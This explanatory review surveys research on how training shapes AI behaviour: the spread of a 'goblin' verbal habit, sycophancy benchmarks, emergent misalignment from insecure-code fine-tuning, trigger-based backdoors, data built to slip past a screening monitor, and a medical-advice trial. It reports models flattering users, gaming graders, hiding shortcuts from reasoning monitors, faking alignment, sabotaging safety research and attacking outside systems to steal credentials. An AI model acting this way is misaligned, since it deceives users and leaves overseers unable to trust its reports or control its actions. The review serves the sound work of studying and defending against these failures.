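The Nerdy reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. OpenAI tracked outputs with and without the prompt during training and found that goblin mentions rose by nearly the same relative proportion in both. This is probably because a model uses the same weights under every prompt, so an adjustment that makes "goblin" more probable in one setting can make it more probable in others. Reinforcement learning does not guarantee that a habit stays in the setting where it was rewarded.

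Two rates can grow by the same proportion while differing greatly in absolute terms. Suppose that goblins appear in 78 of every 10,000 Nerdy responses and in 1 of every 10,000 others, which matches the ratio above. If training doubles both rates, they rise to 156 and 2 per 10,000. Someone using ordinary ChatGPT would probably never notice the change. But ChatGPT gives 39 ordinary responses for every Nerdy one, so the ordinary responses contain a third of all the goblins.

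A second route ran through the training data. Developers often save outputs that a model produced during reinforcement learning and use them as examples in supervised fine-tuning, sometimes for a later model. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded outputs contain a creature word.
3. The model uses the word more often in the outputs it produces during training.
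4. Developers put some of those outputs into the data for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model trained on that data produces the word more readily still.

The researchers searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins. They also found that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons had become similar verbal tics, but that most mentions of frogs were justified.

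OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward signal that favoured goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblins became less common in GPT-5.4 after the personality was retired. GPT-5.5 never offered Nerdy, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Its training had started before OpenAI found the cause. Employees trying GPT-5.5 in Codex noticed the habit immediately, and the company added an instruction to Codex not to mention the creatures. The instruction suppresses the habit without removing it, and OpenAI also published a command that lets the goblin mentions return.

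The explanation is persuasive, but parts of it rest on correlation. OpenAI does not report training the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, which would be the cleanest test, so some other change could have raised goblin mentions under both prompts. The increase in GPT-5.5 is also hard to attribute to one cause, since both the old reward and the recycled data may have contributed.

Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties* reports that most safety-relevant traits in Gemini seem to come from pre-training combined with supervised fine-tuning, not from reinforcement learning. The company's interpretability team had expected otherwise and does not claim that other model families work the same way. If they do, a habit that reinforcement learning produces in one model could matter more once it enters the examples used to train the next.

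But rewarded habits do not always spread to other situations. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment from August 2026 in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, which rewarded cheating because they were faulty or impossible. The model learned to cheat on graded tasks, but in other situations it behaved no worse than the regular model and still refused to help with a terrorist plot. It misbehaved in those other situations only when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. The goblin habit, by contrast, spread beyond the situation in which it was rewarded, and narrow training on bad examples has sometimes changed a model's behavior in general.

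Researchers cannot yet predict which of these will happen. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, published by Apollo Research on 3 December 2026, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Apollo Research writes that discussion of how such traits change still relies mostly on qualitative arguments.

### Comparing the two episodes

The flattery could harm people, while irrelevant mentions of goblins were at worst annoying. Cheng and colleagues found that a single conversation with a sycophantic model made people up to 28% less willing to apologise or try to resolve a conflict, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

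OpenAI recognised the flattery within two days of completing the rollout, but took about four months from the first count of goblins to retire the personality behind most of them. The difference makes sense, because the flattery was blatant and affected advice that people cared about, while one "little goblin" looked like a charming accident. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* quotes Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, as arguing that people were talking about GPT-4o only because it was so bad at being a sycophant. More skilful flattery might have gone uncorrected for months, as the goblins did.

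People noticed both habits before they showed up in any benchmark. Expert testers vaguely noticed GPT-4o's flattery, and then the public did. GPT-5's goblins were noticed by users who found the model overfamiliar and by a researcher who happened to remember two odd words.

A word count was enough to detect the goblin habit, but only once someone knew which word to count. Without knowing that, OpenAI could have compared the frequency of every word between one model and the next. "Goblin" would have stood out, though probably among many harmless changes, and the comparison would have needed a great deal of text to pick up a rare word.

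Flattery is harder to score, because people disagree about how much encouragement is too much. Comparing a new version with the old one on the same prompts avoids part of that problem, since the tester only has to decide which of the two flatters more. After the rollback, OpenAI said that it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that by early summer 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were testing each other's models for sycophancy and other traits.

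### What sycophancy tests show in 2026

Open flattery like that seen in April 2025 appears to have declined. Klem and Peters cite a study in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with two OpenAI models and had each reply graded for overt praise or sycophancy, with 3 as the highest intensity. In ChatGPT, GPT-4o averaged 1.66 and GPT-5 0.78.

Quieter forms remain common. Klem and Peters themselves tested four models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. For 1,000 posts whose authors the forum had blamed, a grading model recorded whether each reply validated the author, softened its criticism or accepted the author's framing of events. For another 1,000 conflicts, the researchers described the same dispute once from each side. If a model told both parties that they were not at fault, the pair counted as sycophantic.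 (As with the paired car wash questions, asking both ways exposes a model that gives everyone the same answer.)

Every test was run twice, once through the public chat apps and once through the developer interfaces. Across all four measures combined, ChatGPT-5.3 gave sycophantic responses 81.6% of the time in the app and 63.6% through the developer interface. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 the figures were 63.8% and 45.4%, and for Gemini 3 Flash 57.4% and 47.1%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was less sycophantic in the app (60.5%) than through the developer interface (68.3%). When DeepSeek judged a conflict from both sides, it cleared both parties in 82.3% of cases through the developer interface and 43.0% in the app.

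The study cannot show what caused these differences, but the apps' instructions to be warm and supportive are one plausible reason. Some of the responses it counts as sycophantic may be ordinary tact, since softened criticism is often kinder and no less honest. Its comparison between app and developer interface is harder to dismiss, because both received the same prompts. An earlier review found that 96% of 113 sycophancy studies mainly used developer interfaces. Most published figures therefore describe versions that few members of the public use, and for three of these four models they would understate sycophancy in the app.

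*SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how long models keep disagreeing with a user who is wrong but keeps arguing. One model played the user, confidently answering each reply with a new argument for up to 25 turns. Half of the 200 questions contained a factual mistake, such as the idea that traffic lights detect cars by weight, and the other half assumed a stereotype. A model "collapsed" when it asserted the false belief or the stereotype as generally true.

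| Model | False fact: collapsed by turn 5 | False fact: by turn 25 | Stereotype: by turn 5 | Stereotype: by turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The factual columns include the 2% to 8% of questions on which a model missed the mistake from the start. Few real users would make two dozen arguments about one question, so the results at turn 5 are more realistic, and even those are high. The results also depend heavily on how the tester argues. DeepSeek V4 Pro collapsed on 20% of the factual questions by turn 5 when the objections followed a fixed script, and on 50% when the simulated user responded to what it had said. Emotional appeals weakened a model's position on 44.3% of the turns that used them, compared with 20.0% for logical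 appeals.

Tang and colleagues suggest that models resist stereotypes better because developers specifically train them not to endorse stereotypes, but do not train them to defend a fact against someone who keeps objecting. For models whose written reasoning was available, that reasoning still contained the correct position in 50% to 89% of the collapses examined. In one run, DeepSeek described agreeing with the user as a lie in its reasoning, then agreed in its reply. Models also had relevant knowledge that their answers did not reflect in some of the impossible requests that Wu and colleagues set.

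Pressure has a similar effect on practical advice. *When AI Tells You What You Want to Hear*, a 2026 study of dementia care, used seven quality criteria to score models' advice about a care measure that involved deceiving the patient. As the social pressure in the prompts rose from the lowest level to the highest, GPT-5's score fell from 7.0 to 4.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 5.4 to 1.6, and Mistral Large's from 6.0 to 0.2. At the highest level, Mistral Large mostly helped carry out the plan without mentioning the risks of deception.

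Developers now publish their own sycophancy results, but readers have to check which older model the new one is compared with. In *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Google's safety report on that model compares it with one older Gemini on some measures and a different one on others, so that the new model always comes out ahead. He calls the sycophancy results the clearest case.

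### Training pressure on written reasoning at Google

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Mowshowitz criticises, also describes what happened when training put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Developers read this reasoning for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to pass a programming test without solving the problem. Google estimated the effect of this pressure by analysing an existing training run that had applied it.

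Vincent Cheng (2026) quotes the report's figures in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with shortcuts became 26% more frequent in its solutions. Anyone monitoring the run by the words in the reasoning would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

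Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the beginning, about 11 of them silently. If the total rose by 26%, it would take 126 at the end, about 46 of them silently. The number that a reader of the reasoning could not see would have roughly quadrupled. (This is only an estimate, because the 26% refers to features that suggest a shortcut and not to confirmed cases.)

A model can satisfy this kind of pressure by solving the problem properly, or by taking the shortcut and leaving it out of its reasoning. Google had a comparable run in which it hid the reasoning, and the wording stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the model to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning, but weaker evidence that it caused the additional shortcuts, which might have increased with training anyway.

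The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. Mowshowitz quotes Google's policy, which is to avoid training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal, so that the reasoning stays informative. He thinks indirect pressure on the reasoning may still be making it less reliable.

Testers can also record a model's actions instead of what it writes about them. The security startup Gray Swan has built a benchmark that measures how often agents cheat across 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated at a rate of 0.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 4.1%, while several other companies' models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, had double-digit rates.

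## Emergent misalignment: narrow training that changed a model's general conduct

Mentions of goblins spread from one ChatGPT personality to the rest of the model's output, but this changed only the model's wording. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training on one narrow task could change a model's general behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with hidden security flaws, and the resulting model sometimes chose Nazis as dinner guests or told bored users to take a large dose of sleeping pills. They named the effect "emergent misalignment" because the training examples contained none of this behaviour. Researchers call a model misaligned when it acts against what its developers intend or against the interests of the people it serves.

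### The insecure code experiment

Owain Evans, the paper's last author and research lead at the non-profit Truthful AI, described the work in an interview with Filan (2025). The training set had 6,000 examples. In each, a user asked for help with a programming task, such as copying a file, and the assistant replied with code that an attacker could exploit. The assistant gave no warning, and the user often seemed to be a novice who might run the code.

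The team then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as which historical figures it would invite to dinner. A second language model scored each answer for misalignment, and the team also read many of the answers. About 6% of answers were misaligned on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20% were misaligned on eight questions chosen because they tended to bring out the behaviour. The original GPT-4o gave almost no such answers in thousands of samples. *Nature* published the study in January 2026. Nature Asia's Japanese press summary, *人工知能*, adds that the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time.

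The model's answers were inconsistent. It might choose the architects of the Holocaust as dinner guests in one answer and Gandhi and Martin Luther King in the next. It also did worse than the original model on several existing tests of deception and other misconduct. But its score on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only slightly, so anyone comparing the two models on that benchmark would have seen little reason for concern.

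Emergent misalignment also appeared in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba Cloud, according to Nature Asia's English summary. GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, gave misaligned answers much more often than GPT-4o. In *Emergent Misalignment*, a talk given in April 2025, Evans (2025) recalled a rise from 20% to something like 60%, but was unsure of the exact number. Evans added that the effect also appears in reasoning models and in models not yet trained on human preferences.

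### What the control conditions rule out

Fine-tuning on any narrow task can make a model erratic on other tasks, and Evans at first suspected that the team had simply broken GPT-4o. To find the cause, the team fine-tuned other copies on different data.

| Fine-tuning data | Answers to unrelated questions | Explanation this counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Secure code, in reply to almost identical requests | Misaligned 1% or 2% of the time at most | Narrow training on code makes a model erratic |
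| Insecure code that the user had asked for, for teaching | No emergent misalignment | Learning to write insecure code is enough |
| Harmful requests that the assistant fulfils | Very rarely misaligned | The training only stripped away the model's safeguards |

The most informative condition framed the insecure code as educational and, according to the summary in *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), did not produce the effect. The assistant writes flawed code in both cases, but a user who requests it for a class gets what they asked for, while the novice in the main experiment is deceived. The model's general behaviour therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant who wrote it.

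The third condition separates emergent misalignment from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. The jailbroken copy would explain how to do something dangerous but rarely volunteered hostile opinions. The insecure code model usually still refused dangerous requests, though less reliably than the original.

### A model that looks normal until the trigger appears

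In another version, the training examples contained insecure code when the user's message included a particular trigger, and secure code otherwise. The resulting model was slightly more misaligned than the ordinary insecure code model when the trigger was present, but showed no such misalignment without it.

Researchers call this a backdoor. An ordinary benchmark contains no prompts with the trigger, so the model passes it. Evans pointed out that a backdoor can also arise by accident. If a developer mixes bad coding examples with good examples of everything else, the model may behave badly only when it writes code. Most tests of conduct use ordinary conversation, so they would miss this behavior.

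Later work by some of the same researchers showed that the trigger need not be in the training data. Schneier on Security's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes their account of a model trained on the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When the researchers told this model that the year was 1984, it adopted the murderous goals of the Terminator in the first film, even though someone reading every training example would have found only good behaviour.

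### Whether anyone expected the result

Betley's team found the effect by accident. Evans told Filan that they had no theory that led them to look for it. They had been studying whether models can describe their own habits, and when they asked the insecure code model to rate its alignment from 0 to 100, it gave itself a low score. Betley wondered whether the score was accurate, tried a few unrelated questions and got the first hostile answers.

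Before publishing, the team surveyed other researchers to see whether they would have predicted this. Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025) quotes Evans's description of the survey. The respondents, who did not know the findings, read a long list of possible experimental results, which included the real ones among other plausible ones, and judged how surprising each would be. Overall, they found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility towards humans.

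Some people nevertheless said they had expected the result all along. *On Emergent Misalignment* quotes one who argued that a model trained to undermine human interests in a narrow domain would obviously do so more broadly. The survey is better evidence than these reactions because respondents had to judge the results before learning which were real. However, it measured surprise rather than forecasts, so it does not show how likely anyone would have thought the outcome was beforehand. A developer who considers a result very unlikely has little reason to test for it. As far as Evans knows, nobody had noticed the effect before November 2024, although models capable of showing it had probably existed for some time.

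### The explanation from learned characters

According to the leading explanation, pre-training on much of the internet teaches a model to predict text by many kinds of writer, including liars, trolls and fictional villains. Post-training makes it answer as a helpful assistant, but the patterns for other characters remain in its weights. Training on code with hidden security flaws makes the model more likely to write such code. It can do this by making the assistant more like a malicious character. Malicious characters also behave badly outside coding, so the model's other answers change too.

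A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the explanation fits the teaching condition. Suppose that the author of a piece of code is conscientious with probability 99% and malicious with probability 1%. A conscientious author hides a security flaw in one program in 1,000, and a malicious one in every second program. After one hidden flaw, the probability that the author is malicious is

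(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 0.83

If a teacher had asked for the flaw, either author would have written it, so the flaw is no evidence of malice and the probability stays at 1%. Fine-tuning changes a model's weights gradually and does not do this calculation, but it may shift the model's behavior in the same direction.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI looked for such characters inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned the model on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and every set produced more misalignment than insecure code did. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than absurdly wrong advice. A version of GPT-4o without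 safety training became misaligned to a similar degree.

Reinforcement learning also produced emergent misalignment. OpenAI rewarded o3-mini, a reasoning model, for wrong answers without giving it examples to copy. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes adopted a "bad boy" persona or named a well-known jailbreak character.

Wang and colleagues examined GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. They compared the features before and after fine-tuning, then tested whether each of the 1,000 whose activity had risen most affected the model's answers. The most influential, which they called the "toxic persona" feature, responded to the speech of morally dubious characters in the pre-training data. Several others among the ten most influential were connected with sarcasm.

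Artificially strengthening the toxic persona feature in the original GPT-4o made it give misaligned answers, and weakening the feature in the misaligned models reduced their misalignment. These interventions are the best evidence for the explanation because they show that the feature influences the behaviour. The feature's activity also separated every misaligned model in the study from every aligned one, but this is weaker evidence because the team had used some of the same models to choose the features.

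Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They searched a million web documents for text associated with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

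*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, 2026) reports that a model can learn to write bad code and otherwise stay the same if its training includes an added penalty. Ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce general misalignment instead, because that solution fits the training data better and survives small disturbances better. The training also doesn't push a model to become fully malicious. Once the model reliably writes insecure code, more training on the same examples changes it little, and in the one experiment where Betley's team trained for longer, misalignment hardly increased.

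OpenAI found the misalignment surprisingly easy to reverse. After 35 further training steps on correct health advice, 0.5% of the insecure code model's answers on the main test were misaligned. But on a broader set of tests, some bad behaviours remained somewhat more common than before the insecure code training.

### From cheating on tasks to other misconduct

Developers do not normally train models on code with hidden flaws, but they often reward cheating by accident. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether rewarding cheating could have similar effects. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that they gave a pre-trained model hints about how to manipulate its rewards, then trained it in real programming environments, where it learned to cheat. According to Jose and Stastny's summary in *Shallow Beliefs* (2026),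 the model also began to fake agreement with its developers' aims, sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals.

The most effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it did not develop the other misconduct. This method, called inoculation prompting, resembles the teaching condition in the insecure code experiment, because an assistant that cheats with permission is not deceiving anyone.

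Jose and Stastny reproduced both results with Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model. They trained it on programming problems with faulty tests, then measured its behaviour in scenarios that included chances to blackmail someone and to frame a colleague. The model became more misaligned in runs where it learned to cheat, unless it had permission to cheat. They also mention a replication by Golechha and colleagues in which permission made no measurable difference, so giving permission may not work for every model or training method.

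They then tried to give the model the same permission in advance, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view in debates, but after it learned to cheat, it was more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. A tester who relied on its stated views would have predicted the wrong result. The four runs with the documents scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on the misalignment scale, while the five runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, the chance of the four highest scores all falling in the first group would have been 1 in 126 (p = 0.008).

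Training a model to cheat does not always make it malicious in general. When OpenAI trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, it scored 0% on the broad misalignment questions, though it became more deceptive and more likely to undermine oversight. Similarly, the version of Claude that Anthropic trained on faulty tasks in the August 2026 experiment misbehaved only when a grader was in view. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) used 80 of Anthropic's real training environments in which they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, even after describing those systems as real. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Qi and colleagues therefore consider reward hacking a plausible contributor to the real incidents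 in which models broke into outside systems during tests.

However, they found no sign of self-preservation or research sabotage. The model's written reasoning was about satisfying the grader, which is hard to reconcile with a general shift towards a villainous character. Learning to cheat can evidently change a model's conduct in more than one way, and in this case ordinary alignment tests gave little indication of a problem.

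### Training data that passes inspection

If bad training examples can change a model this much, developers have good reason to screen their data. Anthropic tested that defence in October 2026. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026), Claude tried to write fine-tuning examples that would make a small research model misaligned and still get past a monitor similar to the company's own. Given enough attempts, Claude succeeded, mostly by placing the misaligned behaviour in fiction and role-play. The test deliberately favoured Claude by letting it practise against the monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. The result shows that such data exist, but the test did not measure how likely they are to occur by chance.

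A month later, *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) reported that bad data with little effect alone can create a backdoor when a developer adds good data. Even testing suspect data by training a model on it can therefore miss the problem.

Their clearest example involves a harmless behavior, answering in German. A copy of Qwen3-8B, instructed to answer only in German, wrote 5,000 lists of numbers in reply to requests from a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words. A second copy trained on these lists alone never answered in German. But a model trained on these lists plus 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt mentioned Michael, and never otherwise. Extra training does not explain the difference, because training on the original 5,000 lists for as many steps produced no German.

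Clarke and colleagues propose an explanation based on regression, and a stripped-down version with invented numbers shows how it works. Let t be the strength with which the model links German to the task of listing numbers, and g the strength with which it links German to the name Michael. With 100 Michael examples and C ordinary ones, training picks the values that minimise

100 (1 − t − g)² + C t² + t² + 9g²

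The first term is small when the task and the name together account for the German in the Michael examples. The second penalises linking German to the task when the other users got no German. The last two terms keep both links weak. The 9 reflects an assumption that linking a behaviour to a name is harder than linking it to the whole task.

With no ordinary examples, t is 0.89 and g is 0.10. The model has learned to link German to the task, so questions about anything else rarely get a German answer, even when they come from Michael. With 1,000 ordinary examples, t falls to 0.01 and g rises to 0.91. The ordinary examples rule out the task as the explanation for the German, leaving the name.

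The effect also occurred with misconduct. The researchers trained a model on examples of reward hacking paired with a permissive prompt of the kind used for inoculation. Under that prompt, 6.7% of its answers were misaligned, about the same as before training. After they mixed in good examples with a normal prompt, the rate under the permissive prompt rose to 15.7%. The rate under the normal prompt did not change, so a company that tested only with that prompt would have missed the increase. The size of the effect in a leading commercial model is unknown, because all the language models in the study were small and one of them learned to answer in German without training on any ordinary lists when it had enough of the other lists.

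### Objections to the findings

One objection is that the rates vary too much to support a general claim. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two small models on three kinds of bad advice, with ordinary chat making up half of the data. Only one of the six combinations produced significant misalignment, at 18%. The ordinary chat probably suppressed the effect in the others. OpenAI also found that the mixture mattered. Bad health advice caused mild misalignment only when it made up at least a quarter of the data, and insecure code only when it made up at least three quarters. These results show that a few bad examples do not reliably corrupt every model. They give developers little help in predicting what will happen, because the outcome depends on the model, the subject and the rest of the data. Clarke and colleagues found that unrelated data weakened the effect they studied, while closely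 matching good data strengthened it.

The 20% figure can fairly be criticized because the team picked its eight questions for bringing out bad answers. The 6% figure avoids this problem because it comes from open questions fixed beforehand. That rate is low, but the model gave practically no misaligned answers before the fine-tuning. OpenAI also reproduced the effect with 44 questions and a stricter definition of misalignment, which counted only malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts. Neutral questions may understate the problem, since a malicious model could answer most of them without revealing its malice.

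A stronger objection is that nobody would train a product on thousands of programs with hidden flaws. When OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on ordinary text written by people, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. Reward hacking is a more realistic source of broad misalignment because it happens in normal training, and the tasks Qi and colleagues used were real.

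Some evidence suggests that ordinary data can also do harm. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) examined UltraChat, a chat dataset that passes OpenAI's filter for fine-tuning, and found examples in it that made models more misaligned on a multiple-choice test. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the examples that weaken a model's safety often look harmless, and that possible causes include direct answers and records of failed tool calls.

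## Medical advice: models that pass the exam and users who are not helped

The insecure code, the flattery and the goblins were all faults in what a model wrote, but a model can also give a mostly sound answer that does not help the person reading it. Researchers at the University of Oxford found this in a randomised trial of medical advice, published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. Many people now ask chatbots for such advice. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a paper on testing how chatbots respond to symptoms, cites a poll in which 32% of American adults had used a chatbot for health information in the past year. Of those users, 41% said a major reason was to look something up before deciding whether to see a doctor or other provider.

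### The Oxford trial

Bean, Rocher and colleagues recruited 1,298 people to represent the adult population of the UK (*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*, 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios that included symptoms, medical history and everyday details. In one, a young man gets a severe headache after a night out; in another, a new mother is constantly breathless and exhausted. Participants had to say what condition might be responsible and what the person should do, from treating it at home to calling an ambulance.

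The researchers randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group used OpenAI's GPT-4o, one used Meta's Llama 3 and one used Cohere's Command R+. The fourth, the control group, used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models. The table combines the results for each model from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* with the results for people from heise's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement?* and Nature Asia's *Medicine* (2026).

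| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | 34.5% at most | 44.2% at most |
| People using their usual methods | 47% | about 43% |

On their own, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in about a third of cases, significantly less often than people who mostly used a search engine.

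The results for the level of care were less dramatic. Even without a participant, the models were right only 56.3% of the time, so their weakness here was visible before any member of the public used them. All four groups of people were right about 43% of the time. Choosing the right level of care arguably matters more for safety than identifying the illness, since a patient who goes to hospital in time does not need to know its name. The control group also did poorly, so the trial gives no reason to think that searching the web is a safe way to decide.

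### How the right answers were lost

The transcripts show that the models named a relevant condition in 65% to 73% of conversations. Right answers therefore disappeared at two points, first when a participant described the case and again when the participant read the replies. Taking 69% as the middle of the range gives a rough division:

0.949 × 0.73 × 0.50 ≈ 0.35

The first number is the models' success rate when given the full scenario. The second is the share of that success that remained when a person described the case, and the third is the share that remained after the person chose an answer. The third number is probably too high, because the 34.5% comes from the best of the three groups and some participants may have thought of a condition that the model never mentioned. Even so, more correct answers were lost when people read the replies than when they described the symptoms.

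According to The Decoder, the models suggested 2.2 conditions on average, while participants settled on about 1.33, and only about a third of the participants' choices were right. The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reports that a model often mentioned the right diagnosis during a chat but the user had dropped it by the end. A participant who had copied down every condition the model mentioned would have done better than the control group.

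The researchers also read 30 conversations closely. About half the time, the mistake seemed to come from the user, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026), reprinted from the New York Times. One participant mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out details such as where the pain was, and the model suggested indigestion when the scenario described gallstones.

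In another case, two participants worked from the same scenario, a bleed around the brain that can be fatal. One told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a neck too stiff to look down and eyes that hurt in the light. GPT-4o suggested a migraine or tension headache and recommended a dark room, fluids and a painkiller. The other described the worst headache ever, which had come on suddenly, along with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o told this participant to go to the emergency room or call emergency services.

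Andrew Bean, the study's lead author, said that "very, very small words make very big differences". But the two messages differed in content as well as wording, because only the second participant said that the headache was sudden. The first participant left out this important detail but did mention two of the warning signs that GPT-4o listed in its reply to the second. GPT-4o gave the first participant reassuring advice without asking how the headache began, a question that might have brought out the missing detail.

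### Exam questions and simulated patients

The researchers then checked whether two cheaper tests would have predicted these results. One was MedQA, a benchmark of questions from medical licensing exams. In 26 of 30 comparisons, a model scored higher on MedQA than people did when using that model, heise reports. This gap is unsurprising, because multiple-choice questions show the right answer among the options. MedQA could still be a useful guide if its scores rose and fell with users' results. But scores above 80% sometimes went with user results below 20%, so a high score gave little assurance that people would do well.

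An exam question also contains all the facts needed to answer it, so MedQA does not test either of the steps where participants lost correct answers. It measures medical knowledge, which the models evidently had.

In the other test, language models played the participants. These simulated patients got better results than real people and did not behave like them, according to The Decoder. A likely reason is that a model can restate the whole scenario clearly and easily read a long reply. Simulated patients are useful for checking whether a chatbot asks sensible questions, but a developer who relied on them here would have overestimated how much the chatbot helped people.

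### Objections and newer models

The trial tested models that were among the best available in late 2024, according to Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots*, and OpenAI has since retired the version of GPT-4o used in it. An OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that current ChatGPT models are much better at health questions and about six times as likely to ask a follow-up question.

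Asking more questions should reduce the first of the two losses, but it matters whether the questions come before the advice. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four cases that began with a vague message. Eight of the 12 first replies included at least three questions relevant to urgency, but nine gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any. In one case the patient reported vomiting and guessed it was food poisoning. Later messages revealed diabetes and a skipped insulin injection, which together with the other symptoms suggested a dangerous complication. None of the three models had asked about chronic illness or regular medication in its first reply. A person who felt very ill might have read the advice on bland food and closed the chat before mentioning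 the diabetes or the missed injection.

When the researchers instructed the models to ask first, none gave home care advice before the patient had answered. But only one of the three asked about illness or medication at the start of the vomiting case, so asking first did not guarantee that a model asked the right question. Because the team ran each case only once per model in each condition, and physicians wrote the cases to expose this problem, the results show that newer models can still make the mistake but cannot be used to estimate how often.

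Kopka, He and Feufel (2026), in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, tested how well 22 ChatGPT models chose a level of care in 45 cases, giving each model each case ten times. The best model was right 74% of the time, and newer models were not better overall.

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al.) tested the health service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. The service recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, although it handled well-known ones such as stroke correctly. OpenAI objected that people normally give ChatGPT Health more context through follow-up questions, according to Word & Brown's *ChatGPT Health ‘Under-Triaged’ Half Of Medical Emergencies In A New Study*. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) also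 attributes part of the measured failure to the way testers pose the cases. The objection is reasonable, but people in the Oxford trial could hold a conversation and still did badly.

Another objection is that the participants were not ill, which could have affected the results in either direction. A real patient can remember details that the scenario leaves out, such as when a headache began, and has a stronger reason to read the reply carefully. However, the participants had a written summary of the relevant facts, which a frightened person at home does not have.

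The researchers also accessed the models through developer interfaces, where answers can differ from those in the public apps. Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise that the figures for models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. The 94.9% is best understood as the success rate of a model given a complete and competent description.

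The choice of control group also limits the conclusion. Comparing chatbots with people's usual methods can show whether a chatbot improves on those methods, but not whether it would help someone who has no other source of advice, or how it compares with a nurse on a telephone line.

### Trials with people's own health problems

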